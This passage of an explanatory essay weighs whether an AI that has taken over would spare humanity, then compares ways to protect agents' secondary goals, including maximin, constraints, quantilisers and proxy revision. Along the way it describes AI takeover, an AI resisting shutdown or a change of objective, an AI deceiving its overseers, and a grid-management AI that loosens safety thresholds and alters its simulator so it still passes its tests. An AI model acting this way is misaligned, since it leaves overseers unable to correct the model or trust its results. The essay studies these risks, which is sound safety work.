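Some optimists argue that superintelligent AIs, meaning ones far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An AI trying to get as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up that share of the energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and nobody can count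 on getting $77 from him just because he would hardly miss it.

This argument is about an AI that gives human survival no weight. Leaving the gap would lower the AI's total very slightly, so it has no reason to leave one. Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that the size of the Solar System will protect us. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the same case in a model of economic growth, where the AI maximises some good that people do not need and diverts all energy and materials to it.

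*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives further reasons why an indifferent AI would not simply mine asteroids instead. It could burn plants and animals for energy as well as taking the Sun's energy. The people it spared might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it.

Others hope that an indifferent AI would trade with people. Yudkowsky answers that a weaker country can gain from trade with a stronger one, but nothing guarantees that its people will earn enough to keep their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but most were replaced. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a more optimistic view and looks for conditions in which even an AI that doesn't care about people would spare them, such as competition with other AIs for what people produce.

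### Why a slight concern might be enough

Replying to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that sparing people would use up between a trillionth and a billionth of an AI's resources. Most of this comes from delay, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is roughly $100 a year. Societies spend far more on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods that most of the people paying don't believe in.

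The condition for survival is simple if we measure everything as a share of the resources the AI could ever use:

utility = (share used for other goals) + e if humans survive

If the AI lets people die, it uses everything for its other goals and gets 1. If sparing them costs a share c, it gets 1 − c + e. It therefore spares them when

e > c

Suppose human survival matters a millionth as much to the AI as all its other goals combined, and takes a billionth of its resources. Each unit of resources spent on survival would then add 1,000 times as much utility as a unit spent on anything else, so a maximiser would secure survival first.

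Yudkowsky and Soares accept this inequality. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they estimate that keeping 8 billion human bodies running takes 800 gigawatts. This is only about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, but they argue that the AI would supply it only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with that power.

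Yudkowsky also argues that companies will keep building AIs that work tirelessly at hard problems, because those are the most profitable. If such an AI ends up with a hundred goals, at least one of them can probably always use more energy, which is a good reason to expect the AI to want all the sunlight. But an AI with one insatiable goal would still leave Earth its share if e were above c.

His comparison with Arnault raises another difficulty, which is that an AI's slight concern for people may compete with many others. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, according to a reader of *The Sun is big*, so he does pay for some things besides his own comfort. But he could afford only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. If an AI had a million slight concerns that each needed a billionth of its resources, it could satisfy them all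 with a thousandth of those resources, but if it had many billions, it would have to choose among them.

The case for survival rests on three premises, and each has its critics.

| Premise | Why critics reject it |
|---|---|
| The AI gives human survival some weight | Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem |
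| The concern is cheap to satisfy | The AI may want ever more of what it cares about, or a short delay may cost more than survival is worth to it |
| Keeping actual humans satisfies it best | The AI may prefer altered people, copies or something else entirely |

Christiano's evidence for the first premise is that people care a little about many things, and that training seems likely to give AIs equally messy preferences. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, suggests that acquiring incidental concerns may be peculiar to humans, perhaps because of peer pressure and our tribal past. This would be hard to settle by experiment, because a tester would have to offer the AI a trade at a billion to one to distinguish a weight of a billionth from zero, and the AI would have to believe the offer.

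Ryan Greenblatt estimated the probabilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He gave an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which left roughly a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be enough. Including other causes of death, such as fighting during the takeover, he expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at 25%.

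The 85% includes deals with others who care about humans, such as alien civilisations that might pay an AI to keep people alive, so it is not an estimate of how likely AIs are to care. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He describes the notes as low-effort, so the figures are best read as one researcher's judgement.

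### A slight concern can still get nothing

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. An AI whose concern for people is linear and unlimited would likewise spend nothing on them, for the reason given in the section on extremes.

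Whether people survive therefore depends on the shape of the term as well as its size. In this table, w is the value of a unit of resources used for people relative to a unit used for other goals.

| What the AI wants for people | Utility | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | other share + e if they survive | Survival if e is above c, otherwise nothing |
| As many resources as possible | other share + w × human share | Nothing if w is below 1 |
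| Some resources, with diminishing returns on both sides | log(other share) + e × log(human share) | A share of e / (1 + e), or about e when e is small |

Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he means being willing to spend perhaps a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. The logarithmic agent in the last row behaves this way, since it spends the same share of its resources however much it has. The reader thought this described people and committees fairly well but fit agents trained by reinforcement learning poorly.

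Their disagreement matters most when the AI becomes more capable. If human survival is worth a fixed amount to the AI, rather than a fixed share of everything it could have, it may spare people at first but let them die once it is more capable.

Another reader of the Redwood Research post gives the example of an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion units. If it can reach only the Solar System, the most it could gain by killing them is 1,000 units, so everyone is safe.

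Suppose this AI can reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and that every year of delay puts a billionth of them out of reach. If it waited a month, it would lose about 8 billion stars, worth 8 trillion units, which is 1,000 times the value it places on all human lives together. It would therefore wait only about 42 minutes for us, whereas the reader expected it to slow its expansion for people's sake even if it could spread across the universe. Greenblatt thinks digitising people's brains might take only a trillionth of all resources, but that is still more than the AI would give up to save us.

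The weights are the same in both cases. As with the workshop's inspections, the AI's good treatment of people while it was confined to one star would have been very weak evidence of how much it cared.

Keeping a person alive may also become more expensive. A reader of *The Sun is big* imagines an AI that would pay $1 for your survival. That is enough while air and food are readily available. But once an industrial economy has begun to take Earth apart, you would need an artificial habitat that supplies both, which would cost more than $1.

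### Whether actual humans are what the AI wants

An AI can care enough about people to keep them alive and still prefer something else in their place. Suppose survival is worth e and costs c, while a substitute is worth f and costs d. If the AI has to choose between them, it keeps actual people only when

e − c > f − d

Suppose, as before, that human survival adds a millionth to the AI's utility and requires giving up a billionth elsewhere. If slightly altered people would add 1.1 millionths for the same sacrifice, the AI alters them. It does this even though its concern for people is 1,000 times the earlier threshold, because it values the altered people 10% more.

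*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists ways this might happen. An AI that cares about free people getting what they want might grant every wish, including one for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Soares compares such an AI with people who preserve nature but would gladly remove its suffering, and who might end up with something quite different from the original. The AI might also use substitutes that need fewer resources, much like the molecular smiley faces in Arbital's example of edge instantiation.

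Greenblatt thinks that respecting what existing creatures want is a fairly natural concern, so an AI could easily acquire it. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he asked whether people who met aliens on a distant planet would really do something the aliens considered as bad as death, if they would give up almost nothing by leaving the aliens alone. A reader replied with the example of aliens whose highest ambition is to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many people would want to stop them, by force if necessary, and the aliens would see this as a catastrophe.

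The example shows that concern for others can conflict with respecting their wishes, but most people don't want anything as extreme as what the aliens want. An AI would find our ordinary wishes as intolerable as we would find the aliens' wishes only if it had a strong view about how we ought to live. The supplement lists many ways a slight concern could go wrong, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is.

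### Value fragility

The worry about substitutes reflects a broader claim, called *value fragility*, that a powerful optimiser whose values differ even slightly from ours will create a future that is almost worthless to us. Yudkowsky's examples each remove one human value. An AI that does not dislike boredom might repeat a single perfect experience for ever, and one that does not value consciousness might fill the universe with busy, successful beings that feel nothing.

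The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for this claim in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Among familiar options, slightly wrong values mostly favour the same things as the right ones. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the two sets of values may no longer be correlated. The outcome it ranks highest would then be no better by our standards than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us.

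Carlsmith points out that this argument needs an account of when and why the two sets of values diverge. Thomas and Kwa's theorems show that when the errors in an objective are independent of true value, the result depends on how heavy the errors' tails are. A slight difference in values is therefore not enough by itself to ruin the outcome.

Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much, because people's values differ too. Given the power to remake the universe, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would fill it with bliss, while one who wants only to prevent suffering might leave it empty. By the same reasoning, you could not trust anyone else with that much power, or even yourself after reading a book that slightly changed your mind. Either people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, which nobody has shown, or small differences do not always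 ruin everything.

Even if value fragility is true, an AI might let people live. It could leave them one planet and fill a billion galaxies with things they consider worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call that a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and Greenblatt agrees that people would have lost control of a much better future. But they would be alive, and the threshold for sparing them concerns only the resources they need. Value fragility would directly endanger them only if it also applied to the AI's idea of what sparing them means.

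### What competition does to a small concern

People with different values live together partly because none of them can take over everything. Carlsmith suggests that the danger from AI therefore depends as much on the balance of power as on values. But several AIs keeping one another in check would not protect people unless at least one of them cared about people and had enough power to act on that concern.

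Competition can also make a small concern harder to act on. So far c has been what an AI gives up to spare humans when it has no rivals and a month's delay is trivial. Suppose two equally matched AIs are racing for control of everything, and pausing to move people into shelters would cut one AI's chance of winning from 50% to 49%. On average, the AI that pauses loses 1% of all resources. If it values human survival a millionth as much as controlling all resources, that loss is 10,000 times larger than the value it places on our survival. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of complete indifference. Greenblatt also lists an industrial race among the cases where a slight concern would not be enough, along with AIs so impatient that a month's delay would lose them far more than a millionth of what they value.

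Competition might also remove the concern, if AIs that spend nothing on people grow faster and displace those that spend something. This effect is very weak when the spending is small. An AI that starts with one star has to double its resources about 67 times to reach 10^20 stars. If it spends a millionth of its income on people as it grows, it ends up only about 0.005% behind a rival that spends nothing. Pausing its growth once, early in the race, would be far more dangerous to it than this small, permanent spending.

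If all the AIs agreed to pause together, none would fall behind, and they would again lose about a billionth of their resources to the delay. In another exchange, *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, Christiano lists failure to reach such an agreement as one way people could die even if the AIs cared about them a little.

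## Ways to keep every goal from being sacrificed

Designers might try to choose the shape of each goal's utility function before an agent becomes powerful, because the shape of an AI's concern for people partly determines whether they would survive an AI takeover. Designers could also limit how hard the agent optimises, or revise its objective as its behaviour changes.

To compare these remedies, suppose the workshop agent has 100 hours and unlimited material. An inspection takes an hour, and the machines speed up from 1 item an hour to 9. With its original utility function, 2 × items + 1 × inspections, the agent does no inspections at either speed.

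### Changing how the goals combine

The table shows what the agent does under this rule and four others.

| Rule | At 1 item an hour | At 9 items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weights 2 and 1 | 100 items, 0 inspections | 900 items, 0 inspections |
| Product of the two counts | 50 items, 50 inspections | 450 items, 50 inspections |
| Lower of the two counts (maximin) | 50 items, 50 inspections | 90 items, 90 inspections |
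| Inspections first, then items | 0 items, 100 inspections | 0 items, 100 inspections |
| Most items with at least 40 inspections | 60 items, 40 inspections | 540 items, 40 inspections |

Maximising a product gives the same plan as maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms, because that sum is the logarithm of the product. The elasticity of substitution is 1, which is just low enough to keep faster production from reducing inspections. As the elasticity approaches zero, the rule becomes maximin.

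A product needs a meaningful zero, though. If the workshop's log starts with 100 inspections carried over from last year, an agent that makes 1 item an hour does no new inspections, because it now maximises items × (inspections + 100). Negative scores are more dangerous, because two goals at −10 each have a product of 100, and the agent could raise its utility by making both worse.

Multiplying a reward for progress by penalty factors helped in Jaeger and colleagues' driving experiments. But a good rule protects goals only if the agent can follow it. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose scored two totals with logarithms, both of their language models still put everything into one total.

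*Maximin* means making the lowest score as high as possible. At 9 items an hour, the agent could swap one of its 90 inspections for 9 more items, but it would refuse even a million items because the lowest score would fall to 89.

Under maximin, a badly scaled goal can also take up most of the agent's time. Suppose the owner adds customer satisfaction as a third goal, and an hour spent on it raises its score by only 0.01. If the agent can make 1 item an hour, it then spends about 98 of its 100 hours on customers, makes about one item and does about one inspection. Measuring every score as a change from its starting level would help if the only problem were a very low starting score, but not if satisfaction rises this slowly.

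Soft versions of maximin give the lowest score extra influence without ignoring the others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes one with an adjustable number, α. A large α makes the combined score close to the lowest score, and a small α makes it close to the average. One formula that behaves this way is a weighted average, with each score's weight proportional to e^(−α × score). With α at 0.1, the outcome (2, 10) has a combined score of about 4.5, which is higher than the 4 for (4, 4). With α at 1, the combined score for (2, 10) falls to about 2.0, below the 4 for (4, 4).

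The same formula can also make the agent turn down an improvement that harms nothing. With α at 0.1, raising the second score from 10 to 100 lowers the total from 4.5 to 2.0.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) took a different approach, based on loss aversion, in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. Their best function, SFELLA, combines a logarithm with an exponential. For example, such a function might count a gain of x as log(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − e^x. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one goal would then require a gain of about 4.6 on another, and offsetting a loss of 5 would require a gain of about 10^64.

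If we measure the workshop's gains and losses from a starting plan of 60 items and 40 inspections, this function keeps the agent at that plan when it makes 1 item an hour. At 9 items an hour, the agent makes about 304 items and does 66 inspections, so both goals benefit from the faster machines. The starting plan matters, however, because an owner who started with no inspections would have none to lose.

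*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, 2022), an early version of the research, compared SFELLA with an older threshold-based method. SFELLA learned faster on three of four tasks and performed equally well after learning. It also handled changes in the scale of a goal better. The tasks were small simulations, so we can't tell from these results how the function would work in a very capable agent.

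### Priorities and minimums

An agent with strict priorities maximises the most important goal and uses the next one only to break ties. In the workshop, it spends every hour on inspection and makes nothing. It would even give up 900 items for a one-in-a-billion chance of one more inspection. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such agents.

Requiring 40 inspections and otherwise maximising items avoids the empty workshop. *Constrained reinforcement learning* takes this approach, training an agent to maximise one reward while keeping others above set levels. If the machines make 1 item an hour, skipping the fortieth inspection would allow 1 more item, and if they make 9 an hour, it would allow 9 more. The agent does the inspection in both cases, so it acts as if the inspection's value had risen from at least 1 item to at least 9. The minimum holds because this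 implied value rises with the machines' speed, while a fixed weight does not.

The agent will give up any number of items to complete 40 inspections, but none to do a forty-first. At a million items an hour, the fortieth inspection means making a million fewer items. If the workshop buys more machines, 40 inspections may be too few.

The owner also can't replace the minimum with a fixed weight equal to the number of items given up for each inspection. At the higher speed that weight is 9 items, so every split has the same total and the agent may choose any of them. A minimum that applies only to the average still allows runs with no inspections. The agent can average 40 inspections by inspecting for all 100 hours in two runs out of five and never in the other three.

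None of these rules protects a goal that nobody included, such as clean air in the workshop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing attributes applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, so maximising a sum of logarithms leaves a missing attribute at its minimum, just as maximising a linear sum does.

### Whether a single reward is enough

These rules raise the question of whether designers should combine an agent's goals into one number at all. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They meant a *scalar* reward, a single number at each step, and argued that it could represent a weighted combination of goals. They imagined an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn how tides move pebbles, invent tools and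 build a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this agent sounds much like the AI in a well-known thought experiment that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. They recommend keeping a separate score for each goal, because linear weights miss outcomes where the frontier bows inward and a single number can't always represent strict priorities. They add that an agent with separate scores can learn about every goal at once, so it can adapt quickly when people change their priorities.

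Animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. In brain regions that seem to compare different rewards, food has a higher value when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues take this as evidence against a single objective, although a single utility function could also make the value of food depend on hunger.

The best defence of scalar reward covers only some preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can express its preferences by maximising the expected sum of a single reward if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

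| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two prospects, even if it is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change which is better |
| Continuity | Between a better and a worse prospect, some gamble is exactly as good as any prospect in the middle |
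| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a set factor between 0 and 1 |

Strict priorities break continuity, and a minimum on an average can break independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. In the workshop, suppose the agent must average at least 40 inspections and works at 9 items an hour. It prefers 540 items and 40 inspections to 630 items and 30 inspections, because the second plan breaks the rule. Now suppose that, whichever plan it chooses, a coin toss decides whether that plan is replaced with 100 inspections and no items. The averages become 270 items and 70 inspections for the first plan, and 315 items and 65 inspections for the second. Both now satisfy the rule, so the agent prefers the second plan, which yields more items.

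A single reward can still express diminishing returns if it depends on what the agent has already done. If utility is the logarithm of total inspections, the fifth inspection adds 0.22 and the twentieth adds 0.05. Rewarding every inspection equally would turn the logarithm back into a linear term, so the agent must observe a running count of inspections.

A large penalty in an ordinary utility function can also act as a minimum. The owner might give 1 point per item and subtract 10,000 points from any run with fewer than 40 inspections. At 9 items an hour, skipping all 40 would gain only 360 points. But once the machines make more than 250 items an hour, skipping them gains more than 10,000, and the agent stops inspecting. If the owner also caps the points from items at 5,000, the penalty works at any speed.

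I would not reject a reward merely because it is a single number. The owner can avoid much of the danger by choosing terms with limits. But as Vamplew and colleagues argue, separate scores make it easier to see which goal the agent gave up and to choose a different trade-off.

### Whether coherent choice requires a weighted sum

A further objection is that an agent that chooses coherently must end up maximising a weighted sum anyway. The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1955. It concerns a group of people and somebody who chooses on their behalf, and it makes three assumptions:

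1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which are the first four in the table above.
2. The chooser's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the chooser.

It follows that the chooser maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant. To ensure the weights are positive, we also need to assume that the chooser prefers any option that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

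To see why, suppose the workshop has two owners. One cares only about items and the other only about inspections, and each values an even chance of 100 as much as a certain 50. Both are therefore indifferent between an even split of 50 items and 50 inspections and a coin toss that gives either 100 items or 100 inspections. By the third assumption, the agent must be indifferent too. The coin toss is worth the average of the agent's utilities for the two extremes, so the even split is worth the same average and cannot be better than both extremes.

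But Harsanyi's theorem adds up *utilities*, which need not be linear in items or inspections. If each owner values 25 for certain as highly as an even chance of 100 or nothing, their utilities could be the square roots of these amounts. With equal weights, the sum is then √items + √inspections, and the agent prefers the even split. The theorem therefore allows diminishing returns, but it rules out maximin applied to the owners' utilities.

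The theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. Some people reject the axiom of independence for choices like these, because they would rather toss a coin for a prize than hand it to one of two equally deserving people. A goal such as inspections, unlike a person, has no attitude to risk of its own, so when a single owner designs the agent, the owner can choose the curve for each term, and the theorem restricts the design very little.

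More generally, decision theory does not require an agent to want as much as possible of anything. Its utility can have an upper limit, cover only a small part of the world, or depend on the agent's actions as well as their results. For example, the workshop agent could earn 1 point in every fifth hour for carrying out an inspection, and 1 point in every other hour for doing what an expert at making items would do. It would carry out 20 inspections at either speed, and make 80 items at the old speed and 720 at the new one. It could earn at most 100 points, and skipping an inspection would lose a point and gain nothing, however fast the machines were.

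Chess programs work within similar limits. A program that considers only legal moves never tries to win by breaking into its opponent's computer, and it can still beat every human player.

Such agents are possible, but developers may find them harder to train or less useful. For example, a trading firm learns its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating people. They argue that the promise of very capable AI depends on scoring outcomes, because we can then reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it ourselves.

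Neth adds that coherence should not reassure us, because an AI can obey all the axioms and still maximise a utility function that has nothing to do with what people want. Limiting utility does not limit what an agent does either. In Armstrong's example, an AI whose goal is exactly 15 widgets still has a reason to keep making more certain that it gets them.

### Choosing something less than the best

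Designers can also stop the agent from always picking the plan with the highest score, without changing its goals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an agent, called a *quantiliser*. Taylor was concerned about an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts with a *base distribution*, a set of odds for plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as the plans that human managers have used. It ranks these plans by utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative odds the same. It picks any given plan with a probability of at most p/q, where p is the plan's probability in the base distribution. Suppose one plan in a million in the base distribution removes the blade guards to save time, and this plan has the highest total utility. A maximiser always picks it,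 but a quantiliser that uses the top tenth picks it once in 100,000 choices.

How well inspections are protected depends on the base distribution. If every number of inspections from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the top tenth of plans have between 0 and 10 inspections, with an average of 5. If past managers did between 30 and 50, again with every number equally likely, the top tenth average about 31. These averages are the same at 1 item an hour and at 9, because faster machines do not change how the plans rank.

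*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the method is appealing because it lets us trust a class of actions without trusting every action in it. It also warns that stronger optimisation brings new kinds of failure, and that at the highest levels of optimisation, other agents may deliberately manipulate the measure the optimiser relies on.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent chooses at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ, and a theorem limits how badly it can do. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most 10 have false rewards, and true rewards run from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, the theorem assumes that at least 100 states qualify. Even if 10 of those have a true reward of 0, the average true reward is at least 0.81. If δ is 0.99, the assumption guarantees only 10 states,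 and all 10 may have false rewards.

Quantilisers have two main weaknesses. If an agent chooses at random from the top tenth of its actions in each of 100 hours, a disastrous sequence could become up to 10^100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the agent needs to rank whole plans instead. A quantiliser also rarely finds anything that the base distribution almost never produces. If one plan in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, an agent that chooses from the top hundredth of plans has at most a one in 10 million chance of picking it.

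In November 2026, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested a related method on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The controller generated 75 candidate actions and picked the one with the highest score. With more candidates, the highest score is more likely to be too high, so the paper also tried *soft selection*, which makes higher-scoring candidates more likely, but not certain, to be picked. It repeated the test with three kinds of error.

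| Type of error | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive dynamics | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive dynamics | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Output noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Soft selection improved every result a little. But each row uses a different strength of selection, and no single strength was best for every error and both measures. A designer who does not know which errors to expect would probably gain less.

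*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism instead, marking down answers whose scores may be unreliable. It builds on a technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs, in which one neural network learns to predict another's output and tends to do badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. The paper proves that this works better than choosing the answer with the highest score, but only in a simplified model that is not meant to be realistic.

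### Holding back capability

Designers can also restrict what the agent can do. If the owner again supplies material for only 60 items, an agent that makes 9 an hour finishes them in under 7 hours and spends the other 93 on inspections. Its objective has not changed, but the owner gets up to 840 fewer items.

AI developers more often stop training early or penalise the system for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Stopping early helped in the experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, although it lost some reward, and penalties helped in experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues.

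A fixed penalty can have less effect as the agent gains more from each hour. The formula from the section on capability shows this when λ is 0.01 and the baseline treats every split of the workshop's hours as equally likely. At 1 item an hour, each inspection lowers the total by 1, and the agent does about 42 inspections on average. At 9 items an hour, each inspection lowers the total by 17, and the average falls to about 6. The owner would have to reduce λ to keep the same number of inspections.

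Marklund and colleagues argue that some restriction is unavoidable if the objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information designers must supply to make such an objective safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes they must list before one is likely to be achievable. For a program that maintains software over a long period, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

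One example is an AI that manages the software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. This is very pessimistic, since an AI that learns that one blackout is bad can usually infer that others are too. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but argue that such grouping would not help much if all the outcomes in a group tend to be achievable or unachievable together. The weak point of the argument is still how much real AIs can generalise about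 human values. Marklund and colleagues suggest reducing risk without giving up capability by having AIs keep learning people's preferences while they work.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens if people can change the proxy at regular intervals. If people know nothing about how the agent raises its proxy score, they can guarantee that it does no harm only by switching it off immediately, because it might otherwise ruin well-being for a negligible gain in revenue. The results improve if the agent lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only when this helps it to raise one that the proxy includes.

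They also consider an agent that leaves every attribute missing from its proxy unchanged. If the proxy is suitably chosen, gains in it are then gains in true utility. A workshop agent that maximises only items but keeps inspections at 40 would make 540 items at the new speed. However, it is difficult to get an agent to leave alone the many things that nobody has written down.

Their strongest result combines this restriction with regular updates. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the increase in cost. At each update, people put the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity into the proxy, and the agent holds everything else constant. Under their assumptions, the process converges to the best feasible state.

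The recommender system needs only two rounds. Its limit applies to the sum of the squares, so lower attributes have higher sensitivity.

| Proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue + diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Engagement quality + well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this method requires. The proxy in the last row, for example, includes well-being. People also need to know how each attribute affects true utility to calculate sensitivities. The agent must hold constant attributes that may be impossible to measure, and the proof relies on compactness, which Neth considers too strong a condition. Using several proxies does not solve the problem either, since they may all leave out the same thing.

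Neth's own proposal, *chill optimisation*, requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They start with the best proxy they have, stop the agent when things get worse, then look for a better proxy and try again.

Suppose the recommender's designers use the original proxy of revenue plus engagement quality, but check true utility each time both attributes have risen by 1. True utility reaches 20 when both are at 5 and falls to 19.5 when they are at 6. The designers then stop, with true utility well above the 14.1 they would have ended with without these checks.

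Neth acknowledges that this might not leave people better off than at the start, because things may get worse immediately. The harm may also appear late or seem to have another cause. In the workshop, extra items appear the same day, while the first injury from a loose blade guard may come months later, and the owner might then blame a careless worker. A linear agent may also give up all 100 inspections at once when its machines pass a certain speed, so there would be no gradual decline to act on.

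The agent also has to let people stop it or change its objective. An agent that maximises its current utility function has a reason to resist, since pursuing a new objective would usually score lower on the old one. Neth thinks getting AIs to accept being switched off is still easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

Vamplew and colleagues propose an agent that works out the best plan for each possible way of trading off its goals, then follows the plan that fits its current priorities. An overseer reviews the results regularly, not only after an incident. When the workshop's machines speed up, the agent could show the owner the new frontier, from 900 items and no inspections to 100 inspections and no items. The owner might choose 540 items and 40 inspections, or decide that faster machines need 60 inspections.

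The agent would also ask for help when it was unsure which trade-off people wanted. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The AI should ask a responsible person or shut down safely, but if the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the AI has to act first and let people review the decision afterwards. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might deceive its overseers or act in ways too complex for them to understand.
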